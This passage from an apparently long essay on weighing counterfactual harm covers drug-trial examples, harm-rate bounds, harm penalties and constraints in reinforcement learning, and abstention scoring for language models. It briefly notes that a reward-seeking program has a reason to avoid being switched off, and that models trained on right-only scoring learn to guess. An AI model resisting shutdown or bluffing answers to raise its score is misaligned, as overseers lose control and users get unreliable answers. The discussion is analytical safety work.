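The two sides also agree in cases where doctors can tell in advance whom a treatment will harm. In Mueller and Pearl's example, treatment helps 49% of men and harms 21%. Those figures come from combining a trial with the outcomes of men who chose for themselves, 70% of whom chose treatment. Dawid and Senn work out from these numbers that men who want the treatment never recover without it, and men who don't want it never recover with it. A doctor who gives each man the option he wants would therefore harm nobody, and 70% would recover, compared with 49% if every man were treated and 21% if none were.

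Comparing average results among men who want the treatment and among men who don't leads to the same decision as trying to avoid counterfactual harm. Sarvet and Stensrud derive a general result of this kind in their rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl. The disagreement arises when the doctor can't learn what the man would have chosen. Dawid and Senn doubt that real data would ever support such neat conclusions, because the men in the trial and the men in the records would have to be alike.

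### Fixed or chancy outcomes

Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of the counterfactual approach, treats chance as a matter of ignorance. In his view, if we knew enough about a patient, we could say for certain what each treatment would do. Dawid and Senn object that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines everything that will happen, and that even then doctors must decide with the information they have.

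In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a position between them. He agrees with Dawid that some simple systems involve real chance, which no realistic hidden fact would remove. But he thinks we can still give a probability for what would have happened. If a model already includes every cause of an outcome, nothing is left that could link a patient's result on one drug to their result on another, so the two results must be independent.

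Suppose that all patients in the running trial are alike and that chance alone decides who recovers, with a 50% probability on the old drug and 54% on the new. Beckers's reasoning then implies that 27% of patients (0.54 × 0.50) recover only on the new drug and 23% (0.50 × 0.46) recover only on the old. A hospital with a K above 27/23, or about 1.17, would keep the old drug, although the new one improves every patient's chances. The same calculation gives 25% helped and 25% harmed when patients swap one pill of the old drug for an identical pill. Such a swap harms nobody, so if outcomes are chancy in this way, Gelman and Mikhaeil are right to compare probabilities and not individual results.

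Population 2 is different if its 20% are specific people, such as those with a particular gene, who would certainly lose their cure on the new drug. A hospital that refuses to switch is then protecting them. So whether outcomes are fixed or chancy determines whether there is a group of victims to protect, but not how much their protection is worth. Even if someone has already spun both cylinders in the roulette game, so that each player's fate with each gun is settled but unknown, the player should still take the gun with seven chambers.

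Fixed fates also don't determine the harm rate. The score of −1/21 assumed that the two guns' results were unrelated. If everyone who would die with seven chambers would also die with six, switching would save one player in 42 and kill none. The original rule would then give switching a score of 0.5 × 1/42 = +1/84, so the player would switch.

Koch and colleagues object that comparing probabilities is not a well-defined remedy. A utility defined only for life and death doesn't assign a score to a 5/6 chance of life, and it can be extended in many ways. For instance, multiplying the chance of living with one gun by the chance of dying with the other gives −1/21 again. They also show that, under mild conditions, the remedy turns a choice between two options into an ordinary one. In the roulette game, the player then picks the gun with the higher chance of survival, whatever the value of K.

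Another objection is that the remedy itself violates the independence axiom. Suppose a doctor has given a patient a new drug, and prefers the case where only the new drug would save the patient (the good case) to the case where only the old drug would (the bad case). By the axiom, the doctor should also prefer a 40% chance of the good case and a 60% chance of the bad case to the bad case for certain. But in that mixture, the patient's chance of survival is 40% with the new drug and 60% with the old one, so the new drug scores zero because it doesn't increase the chance of survival. The bad case for certain also scores zero, so the doctor is indifferent between the two.

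But the extra weight on harm doesn't always vanish. Suppose the new drug raises the chance of a cure from 50% to 70% for half the patients and lowers it to 38% for the other half, and the hospital can't tell them apart. The average is again 54%. If the hospital compares probabilities for each patient before averaging, it counts a gain of 10 points and a loss of 6. With K = 2 the loss counts as 12, so the hospital keeps the old drug. The remedy removes the extra weight only from harm that comes from chance within a patient, so harm that comes from differences between patients still counts extra.

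Researchers can sometimes measure those differences by treating the same people more than once. Dawid and Senn describe a study that compared two formulations of a drug by giving each volunteer each formulation twice. The repeats would have shown whether some people consistently absorbed one formulation better. The study found no evidence of this, and the average over all volunteers was a better guide to each person than that person's own results. The method suits drugs whose effects wear off, but it can't be used when the outcome is death, the case where people feel most strongly that harm should count for more.

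## Which default counts, and can data show harm against it?

To give harm extra weight, a hospital needs a default to measure harm against and an estimate of how many patients do worse than they would have under that default. In the running trial, the default has always been the standard drug, but a different default can change the answer.

### One act, several defaults

Richens and colleagues compare two hypothetical treatments. Half of all patients recover untreated, treatment 1 has no effect on 40% of patients, and treatment 2 kills the 20% who are allergic to it. If these three traits are unrelated, we can count how many of 100 patients die but would have lived under each default.

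| What the doctor gives | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but it harms 16 patients compared with treatment 2. Those 16 patients die under treatment 1 and would have died untreated, but treatment 2 would have cured them.

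Richens and colleagues think that a question about harm usually implies a default. Someone who asks whether a drug is harmful normally means compared with a placebo or no treatment. If the guidelines call for a treatment and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is that treatment, so the doctor's neglect can count as harm. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the default is doing nothing, so walking on fails to help but does no harm. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default.

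Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. As Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a program driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. For programs that can hand control to a person, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to use the performance expected from always handing over as the default, which is worse if the person is less capable.

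Records usually exist of the results of standard practice and the previous policy, but using either as the default favours whatever came first. In Population 2, switching from the old drug to the new one helps 24 patients in 100 and harms 20, and switching back helps 20 and harms 24. With K = 2, a hospital keeps whichever drug it starts with. Two hospitals with the same information and the same values can therefore have different cure rates, 50% with the old drug and 54% with the new one.

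### A level set by moral judgement

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility rather than a default action. This utility can reflect what a person is entitled to expect. An act harms someone if it leaves them below this level and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused the outcome they got rather than a better one. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. Two people can agree on every fact about a case of euthanasia and still disagree about whether the doctor harmed the patient, because they set the default utility differently. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage.

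*Quantifying Harm*, by the same three researchers, measures harm from the default or from the better possible outcome, whichever is lower. If the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, a diner who leaves $1 but could have left $30 does $19 of harm, because the $20 default is lower than $30.

They also give the example of a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, 8 seconds away. Bob, the driver, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If no injury scores 1, the injury from the fence 0.5 and a collision 0, the car benefited Bob by 0.5 compared with doing nothing, but harmed him by 0.5 compared with no injury. The manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Bob says he would have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car also harmed him by 0.5 compared with alerting him, and the manufacturer's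 excuse fails.

In the running trial, a moral level can remove the asymmetry. Suppose patients are entitled to a cure whenever either drug would provide one. In Population 2, the new drug then harms the 20 patients in 100 whom only the old drug would cure, and the old drug harms the 24 whom only the new drug would cure. An extra penalty on harm, however large, favours the new drug. If patients aren't entitled to a cure, neither drug harms anyone. Either way, the hospital does what the symmetric rule recommends. To favour the old drug, someone has to argue that patients are entitled to the cures it provides but not to those that only the new drug would provide. This is easier to argue for patients who are already taking the old drug than for people who have just fallen ill.

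Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them can never do harm, even if the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, and that no action can be more harmful than itself. We can count the allergic reaction as harm by comparing treatment with no treatment. Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample to measuring harm against a default level. Bob has $1, Alice uses his credit card to steal from him, and a colleague gives him the amount she stole. If the default level is $1, the theft counts as harmless because Bob ends up with $1 again.

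### When the default is harmful

Suppose the guidelines call for treatment 2. A hospital that uses the guidelines as its default counts no harm from treatment 2, although the treatment kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived untreated. Switching to treatment 1 would save 16 patients and lose 16 others. With K = 2, each loss counts twice, so the switch scores 16 − 32 = −16 and the hospital keeps using treatment 2. If it had compared both treatments with no treatment, it would have chosen treatment 1, which harms nobody. The extra weight on harm therefore keeps the more harmful treatment in use, and raising K lowers the score for switching even further.

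No treatment is the better default in this case, but it would be a poor one for a disease doctors have long been able to cure. Suppose 90% of patients recover on the standard drug and nobody recovers without treatment. A new drug that cured only 60% would do no harm compared with no treatment. With that default, the hospital would still prefer the old drug for its higher cure rate, but it would give no extra weight to the patients who would lose a cure by switching.

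### Defaults that move

A program that acts many times also has to decide when the default begins. Researchers have studied this for programs that should finish a task without causing side effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a family of methods that replace the task reward with

task reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and the default state),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

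*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three defaults. If the default is the state of the world when the program started, the program is penalized for every later change, including changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to interfere with people's actions and natural events. If the default is what would have happened had the program never acted, the program has a reason to undo its own work. For example, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The program earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, then puts it back because the vase would have broken had the program never acted.

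The third default is doing nothing from the current moment on. This gives the program no reason to put the vase back, but it also removes good reasons to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a program that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The penalty for the vase applies when the program opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce it. The paper suggests measuring from a world in which the program never acted, and writing the task reward so that the program loses reward if it undoes its task. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state. A program that keeps earning rewards after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that the problem was still unsolved.

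Hospitals also have to choose which default to compare a new drug against. Suppose several changes of drug have raised a hospital's cure rate from 50% to 60%. A new drug that cures 55% of patients is better than the original default but 5 points worse than current practice. Current practice seems the better comparison, although small losses accepted at each change can add up.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures harm one step at a time. For a patient in a given state, it compares the chosen action's outcome at that step with the outcome of the action a reference policy would take. Suppose a drug works well this month but damages the kidneys, so that every drug works less well next month. Next month's comparison starts from the damaged kidneys under both policies, so the harm rate never includes the damage. The program still counts the worse outcomes that follow, but without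 the extra weight it gives to harm.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

The old drug is still the default here. Even if the running trial's cure rates are exact, at 50% for the old drug and 54% for the new one, the hospital can't tell how many patients the new drug harms, as the two imaginary populations showed.

The cure rates do set limits. Let p₀ be the old drug's cure rate, p₁ the new drug's, and h the share of patients whom only the old drug would cure. These patients are all among those the old drug cures, so h can't exceed p₀. They are also among those the new drug fails to cure, so h can't exceed 1 − p₁. And if the old drug cures more people than the new one, at least the difference must lose a cure by switching. Together,

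max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

In the running trial, h can be anywhere from 0 to 46%. If it is 46%, then out of every 100 patients, the new drug cures 50 whom the old drug would have left ill, fails 46 whom the old drug would have cured, and makes no difference to the other 4. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) traces these limits to work by Gadbury and colleagues in 2004.

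Knowing more about each patient can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the hospital's patients into two equal groups.

| Test result | Cured by old drug | Cured by new drug | Least harm possible | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Negative | 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| *All patients* | *50%* | *54%* | *2%* | *14%* |

The formula gives the limits for each group, and averaging these gives the limits for the whole hospital. The test narrows the range from 0–46% to 2–14%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that the right two groups are always enough to get the best possible value of either limit. For the upper limit, the hospital should separate patients whose two cure rates add up to more than 100% from the rest. For the lower limit, it should separate those who do better on average with the new drug.

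However, more detail about patients usually isn't enough to determine the harm rate exactly. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that data can do this only if, for every kind of patient who would change drugs, the result of at least one drug is certain.

Kallus also shows that if the hospital gives the new drug only to patients who test positive, the lower limit on harm falls to zero, as it does for any policy that switches only those groups that do better on average with the new drug. Showing that such a policy harms someone requires evidence from outside the trial. In Mueller and Pearl's example, that evidence came from records of men who chose their own treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud note that a lower limit above zero is enough to detect harm, even if the exact amount of harm remains unknown. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that even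 a hospital that knew the exact harm rate wouldn't know which patients the drug would harm.

### Deciding from the worst case

If the new drug has no extra cost, switching is worth τ − (K − 1)h under the ideal rule described earlier, where τ = p₁ − p₀. Since h is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy that does best under the least favourable possible h. But which h is least favourable depends on the policy the hospital uses for comparison.

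If the comparison is with never using the new drug, the hospital switches only if it can't lose by switching, so τ must be at least K − 1 times the largest possible h. When the two cure rates add up to more than 100%, as they do in the running trial, the largest h is 1 − p₁. The condition is then

p₁ − p₀ ≥ (K − 1)(1 − p₁), which gives p₁ ≥ (p₀ + K − 1)/K.

With K = 2 and p₀ = 50%, the new drug has to cure 75% of patients. That is 25 points more than the old drug, just enough to offset the extra weight on harm if the 25% it fails to cure would all have recovered on the old drug.

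The hospital could instead compare itself with the best possible policy, meaning the choice it would make if it knew h. If it switches, its worst regret comes from the largest h and is (K − 1)(1 − p₁) − τ. If it keeps a drug that is worse on average, its worst regret comes from h = 0 and is τ. It should switch when the regret from switching is no larger than the regret from keeping the old drug:

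(K − 1)(1 − p₁) − τ ≤ τ, which gives p₁ ≥ (2p₀ + K − 1)/(K + 1).

With K = 2, this is two thirds, or about 67%. At the trial's 54%, the hospital's regret could reach 46 − 4 = 42 points if it switches but only 4 if it keeps the old drug, so it doesn't switch.

A hospital that compares itself with always using the new drug keeps the old one only if doing so can't lead to a worse result. If the new drug cures more patients, h might be zero, and then keeping the old drug would lose cures. So this hospital switches whenever the new drug's cure rate is above 50%, whatever the hospital's K. The table gives the cure rate the new drug needs under each comparison.

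| K | Compared with never switching | Compared with the best possible policy | Compared with always switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% | 50% |

At K = 2, the choice of comparison changes the required cure rate by 25 percentage points. At a 54% cure rate, a hospital adopts the drug only if its K is below about 1.09 when it compares itself with never switching, or below about 1.17 when it compares itself with the best possible policy.

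When the two cure rates add up to less than 100%, the formulas are different because the largest possible h is p₀. The new drug must cure K times as many patients as the old one in the comparison with never switching, and (K + 1)/2 times as many in the comparison with the best possible policy. If the old drug cures 10% of patients and K = 2, the new drug must cure 20% in the first comparison and 15% in the second.

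Ben-Michael and colleagues call the comparison with never treating overly cautious. In an example they constructed, the rule based on this comparison withholds treatment from many patients whom the ideal rule would treat. They add that choosing at random can reduce the worst regret. In the running trial with K = 2, giving the new drug to about 9% of patients, chosen at random, would reduce the worst regret from 4 points to about 3.7, which seems too small a gain to justify randomizing.

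These rules also guard against an unlikely case, since h could reach 46% only if nearly every patient responded to exactly one of the two drugs. Usually some patients have a milder illness and do better on any drug. If patients whom the old drug would cure are at least as likely as others to respond to the new one, h is at most 50% × 46% = 23%. With K = 2, the required rates then fall from 75% to 67% and from 67% to 60%. The new drug's rate of 54% is still below both.

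Better information about patients helps more. With the blood test and K = 2, the new drug needs to cure only (80 + 100)/2 = 90% of patients who test positive, even when the comparison is with never switching. It cures 92% of them, so the hospital can give it to them and keep the old drug for everyone else.

### Losses that a trial can measure

Koch and Imai look for counterfactual losses that avoid the problem. They assume data from a randomized trial, or records good enough to stand in for one. They prove that such data determine the difference in average loss, or risk, between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive in the potential outcomes. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and on only one potential outcome. It can also include a term that depends on all the potential outcomes but not on the decision, since that term cancels when we compare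 policies.

The running trial shows why extra weight on harm fails this test. Let Y₀ be 1 if the old drug would cure a patient and 0 if not, and define Y₁ in the same way for the new drug. Switching gains 1 for a patient whom only the new drug would cure and loses K for a patient whom only the old drug would cure, so the change in utility is

Y₁(1 − Y₀) − K × Y₀(1 − Y₁) = Y₁ − K × Y₀ + (K − 1) × Y₀Y₁.

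The trial gives the averages of Y₁ and Y₀. But the product Y₀Y₁ is 1 only for patients who would recover on either drug, and the trial can't show how many there are. They make up 50% of Population 1 and 30% of Population 2. The last term disappears only if K = 1.

A hospital could drop that term and use Y₁ − K × Y₀, which the trial can measure. This is an ordinary utility in which a cure by the old drug is worth K times a cure by the new one. With K = 2, the new drug would have to cure every patient to match an old drug that cures half of them. The rule would also count a loss when a patient who would recover on either drug switches to the new one.

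Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss. Two drugs allow only one comparison, which an additive loss splits into a part that depends on the old drug's result and a part that depends on the new drug's result. An ordinary loss can assign each part to the corresponding drug. A hospital choosing between two drugs therefore has to give up either the separate weight on individual harm or the ability to measure its loss from a trial.

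With three or more actions, an additive loss can express more. In the bail example, suppose 80% of arrestees would commit no crime if released, 90% would commit none under supervision, and detention prevents all crime. If the penalty for needless restriction is 1 for each more lenient option that would have led to no crime, it averages 0.8 for supervision and 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for detention. Both figures can be calculated from the two percentages alone. No ordinary loss can reproduce this, because it scores detention only by what happens under detention. The penalty for harm to the public isn't additive, because it depends on the share of arrestees who would commit a crime if released but not under supervision, which could be anywhere from 10% to 20% given the same two percentages.

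The judge could remove this uncertainty by assuming that supervision never causes a crime. The share would then be exactly 90 − 80 = 10%. Koch and Imai show that when outcomes are either good or bad, and each step from one action to the next can only help, every counterfactual loss becomes additive. For two drugs, though, this means assuming that the new drug harms nobody, and the hospital wanted to find out whether that is true.

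### Assuming how the outcomes go together

A hospital that wants to keep its extra weight on harm can make an assumption about the joint outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. A correlation ρ describes how closely a patient's results under the two actions go together. When results are scores on a continuous scale and follow bell curves, the common Gaussian copula gives the harm rate

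Φ((m₀ − m₁)/σ), where σ² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁.

Here m₀ and m₁ are the average scores under the default and the alternative, σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the normal probability used earlier. Suppose patients score 50 on average with the old drug and 54 with the new one, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The table shows the harm rate for these scores and for the cures in the running trial. For cures, the method assumes that each patient has a hidden score for each drug and is cured if that score passes a threshold.

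| Assumed ρ | Harm rate, scores | Harm rate, cures | Hospital switches if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 42% | 46% | 1.09 |
| 0 | 39% | 23% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 15% | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | any K |

The last column refers to cures. All five rows fit the trial equally well. A hospital with K = 2 would adopt the new drug only if it assumed a correlation above about 0.93, and the trial can't test that assumption.

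*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts that data can't reveal ρ and recommends trying a range of values, as it does with records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With a moderate penalty on harm, the learned policy had an estimated harm rate of 8.1% for ρ = 0, 10.9% for ρ = 0.5 and 11.3% for ρ = 1. For a policy that ignored harm, the estimate was 26.8% at all three values, although the formula would normally give three different rates. The results are therefore better evidence of how ρ changes the learned policy than of how much harm the policy does.

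The choice of copula is also an assumption. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) studies outcomes in ordered grades, such as "worse", "same" and "better", and likewise uses a single number for how closely the two outcomes are related. When it allows for different families of copulas, the combined range of answers is as wide as the bounds that require no copula.

Comparing several studies lets us replace the assumption about ρ with a different one. Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, describe a method by Wu and Mao that needs studies whose patients would fare differently from one study to another without the treatment. The method also assumes that if we knew how a patient would fare without the treatment, knowing which study they were in would not help us predict how they would fare with it.

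To see how this works, suppose a second hospital runs the same trial, and the old drug cures 70% of its patients and the new drug 62%. Let a be the new drug's cure rate among patients whom the old drug would cure, and b its cure rate among the rest. If a and b are the same in both hospitals, then

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.54 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 0.62.

The solution is a = 0.74 and b = 0.34, so in the first hospital the new drug harms 0.5 × 0.26 = 13% of patients. Shahn and Madigan adapt the approach to a single study and stress checking how much the answer depends on its assumptions. For example, if the second hospital's patients were younger, and youth helped more with one drug than with the other, the 13% could be badly wrong. The two trials alone would not reveal the error, but a trial at a third hospital could, because its cure rates would have to fit the same a and b.

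## Penalties, constraints and fallbacks in training

A designer who has chosen a default and a way to estimate harm still has to decide where caution enters the program. Let Y(π) be the average outcome under a policy π, and H(π) its harm rate. A designer who uses a penalty trains the program to maximize

Y(π) − β × H(π),

where β is the price of harm. One who uses a constraint trains it to maximize

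Y(π), subject to H(π) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest harm rate allowed. With a fallback, the program trains on Y(π) alone, and the designer checks the result before using it:

use π if a lower confidence bound on Y(π) − Y(default) is above zero, and otherwise use the default.

This fallback is the test from safe policy improvement, so it guards against a worse average and not against harm to individuals.

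### Subtracting harm from the reward

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the penalty into records of past treatment, which list each patient's state, action and outcome at each time step:

1. Estimate the average and the spread of outcomes for each kind of patient under each action. Combine these with an assumed correlation to get each action's harm rate relative to the reference action.
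2. Subtract β times that harm rate from each recorded outcome.
3. Run fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning method, on the adjusted records.

In the copula example, patients have an average health score of 50 on the old drug and 54 on the new one. With a correlation of 0.5, the new drug's harm rate is 34%. If β is 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.34 = 3.4 points, so a patient who scored 60 on the new drug has a score of 56.6 in the adjusted records. Every similar patient on the new drug loses the same 3.4 points, including those it helped, because nobody can tell which patients it harmed. The new drug's average falls to 50.6, which is still higher than the old drug's. Once β is above 11.6, the program chooses the old drug.

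Fitted Q-iteration deals with decisions that affect later ones. Q(x, a) is an estimate of the total adjusted reward, now and in the future, from taking action a in state x. The estimates can all start at zero. In each round, the program gives every record a target,

adjusted reward + γ × (highest current Q in the next state),

where γ is the discount factor, and fits new estimates to these targets by regression. If γ is 0.9 and the best Q in the next state is 40, the target for the patient above is 56.6 + 36 = 92.6. Each round lets the estimates look one step further ahead. At the end, the program chooses the action with the highest Q in each state.

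The paper illustrates the trade-off with four patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Giving everyone surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step two of the four patients do worse than they would have on medication, so the harm rate is 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of 1/4. Dropping the second surgery loses one point and avoids two harms, so the program drops it once β is above 0.5.

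The right value for the penalty β is hard to know in advance. In one of the paper's simulations, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average outcome from 1.71 to 0.98 without reducing the average loss from harm, which stayed at 0.043.

A fixed penalty can also be too weak. A harm rate cannot exceed 100%, so the penalty at any step cannot exceed β, however large the reward. Suppose β is 12, and a drug lowers the scores of 99 patients in 100 by one point and raises the last patient's by 5,000. The average gain is 49 points and the penalty is 11.9, so the program gives the drug to everyone. An engineer who multiplies all the outcomes by ten but forgets to change β also weakens the penalty relative to the rewards.

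The paper also describes a version that subtracts β times the average loss. This is the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues, with K = 1 + β. For the health scores, the new drug's average loss is 2.3 points per patient, counting patients it doesn't harm as zero, so the program adopts the drug if β is below 1.74. Multiplying the outcomes by ten no longer changes the decision, because the losses grow by the same factor. But a large enough benefit to some patients still outweighs any loss to others.

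### Letting the program adjust the penalty

A constraint with a 20% limit on harm would prevent the program from giving everyone the drug that harms 99 patients in 100, however much the remaining patient gained.

Even so, every penalty gives the same policy as some constraint. Suppose the best policy for a given β harms 8% of patients, and the designer replaces the penalty with a limit of 8%. If another policy within that limit had a better average outcome, it would also have scored higher under the penalty, since it does no more harm. So the original policy is still the best. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* states this result for sequences of decisions.

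The reverse can fail. Imagine a hospital with three possible policies and a limit of 6 harmed patients per 100:

| Policy | Extra cures per 100 patients | Patients harmed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old drug for all | 0 | 0 |
| New drug for some | 4 | 5 |
| New drug for all | 10 | 10 |

Under the limit, the hospital gives the new drug to some patients, but no value of β leads to that choice. Giving it to some patients scores higher than keeping the old drug only if 4 − 5β is above zero, so β must be below 0.8. It scores higher than giving everyone the new drug only if 4 − 5β is above 10 − 10β, so β must also be above 1.2.

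The mismatch disappears if the hospital can use a lottery. Giving the new drug to a random 60% of patients adds 6 cures and harms 6 patients, which meets the limit and beats the middle policy. With β = 1, this lottery ties for best with both of the policies it mixes. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the constrained problem is equivalent to finding the right penalty for harm if the program may mix policies and at least one policy is strictly within the limit.

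The method searches for that penalty per unit of harm, λ. In each round, the program subtracts λ times the recorded harm from the rewards and trains on the result. It then raises λ if the new policy does too much harm, or lowers it if the policy does less harm than the limit allows. In the hospital example, if λ starts at 0.5, giving everyone the new drug scores 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the program chooses that policy. It harms 10 patients per 100, which is too many, so the program raises λ. Once λ is above 1, the program chooses to keep everyone on the old drug, which harms nobody, and lowers λ again. The program keeps switching between the two policies, and over many rounds their average approaches the 60% lottery. The method therefore returns the average of the policies from all rounds, because the latest policy alone would either harm too many patients or give nobody the new drug.

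This back-and-forth makes such training difficult. According to Chemingui and colleagues, earlier methods of this type often oscillated, diverged or learned policies that earned almost no reward. Methods that update λ continuously also need to estimate from old records how much harm each new policy would do, and these estimates are unreliable. The practical version of Chemingui and colleagues' method picks λ from a short list. Two values were enough for good results on standard test tasks, and using more than five added little.

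λ must also be free to rise far enough. If it could not go above 0.8, giving everyone the new drug would always score at least 10 − 8 = 2, and the program would keep harming 10 patients per 100. A constraint whose λ has reached its maximum works like a fixed penalty.

### Penalizing wrong answers

For a language model, the natural default is to answer "I don't know". Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then never scores worse than admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the instructions for each test state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth

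p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 for t = 0.9. It corresponds to K in the threshold K/(1 + K), and the rule is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t.

Other scoring schemes lead to the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so that at t = 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This keeps the penalty below 1 even when t is close to 1. A developer can also give t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with a reward for abstaining and found that the size of this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026)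 grades products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The products receive no information about the penalty, so the test measures how cautious they are as sold.

Stating the penalty in the prompt has little effect on small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With t = 0.75, all twelve scored worse than if they had never answered. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed that share by less than one percentage point with the line in place, and slightly reduced it without the line. The models seem to have responded to the wording of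 the prompt rather than the value of t.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where ignoring the target scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better. In a 2026 case study that Moon describes, four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

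Training on the penalty doesn't necessarily help, and He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a reason in the arithmetic. A common training method has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward of these answers from each one's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose three of four answers are right and one is wrong:

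| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, right / wrong | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
| After subtracting the average | 0.5 / −1.5 | 2.5 / −7.5 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.58 / −1.73 |

The division cancels the difference between the two penalties, so the model gets the same training signal from both. The penalty's size affects that signal only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

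He and colleagues leave out the division. The large penalties for targets near 1 would then dominate training, so the researchers multiply all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. This scaling doesn't affect when answering is worthwhile. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training because fixing it at 0 made the abstention rate swing sharply, and fixing it at 1 left the model treating all targets almost alike.

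The resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 0.1 and 49% when it was 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. A single model can thus learn to respond to the stated target, although its accuracy was still below the 90% target. On one test of factual knowledge, even the larger 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points.

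Caution learned in training can also depend on the wording of a prompt. Moon trained a model to abstain at targets of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75, where it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to more than 90%.

A fallback outside the model avoids this problem because a separate program applies the threshold, so a stricter target can never lead to more answers. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. The program used questions with known answers to turn the response into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability was above t. It released answers to 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct.

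### Agents that act

An agent, a language model that can use tools, may delete a file or send a payment before anyone has checked the action, whereas people can check a chatbot's answer before they rely on it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studies whether later training makes an agent less cautious. The agent receives a task and a list of tools, a second model simulates the result of each action, and a third scores the agent for safety and helpfulness. Agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety they had gained.

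An overall safety score can improve while rare, irreversible mistakes stay as common as before. If deleting the wrong file is 99 times as bad as leaving a useless one, an agent should delete a file only when it is more than 99% sure that nobody needs it. Moon's results suggest that writing this rule into the instructions would not be enough, at least for small models. A developer could instead block the delete command until a person approves it. This protects the files even if the agent is overconfident, though people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

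### Falling back to a single answer

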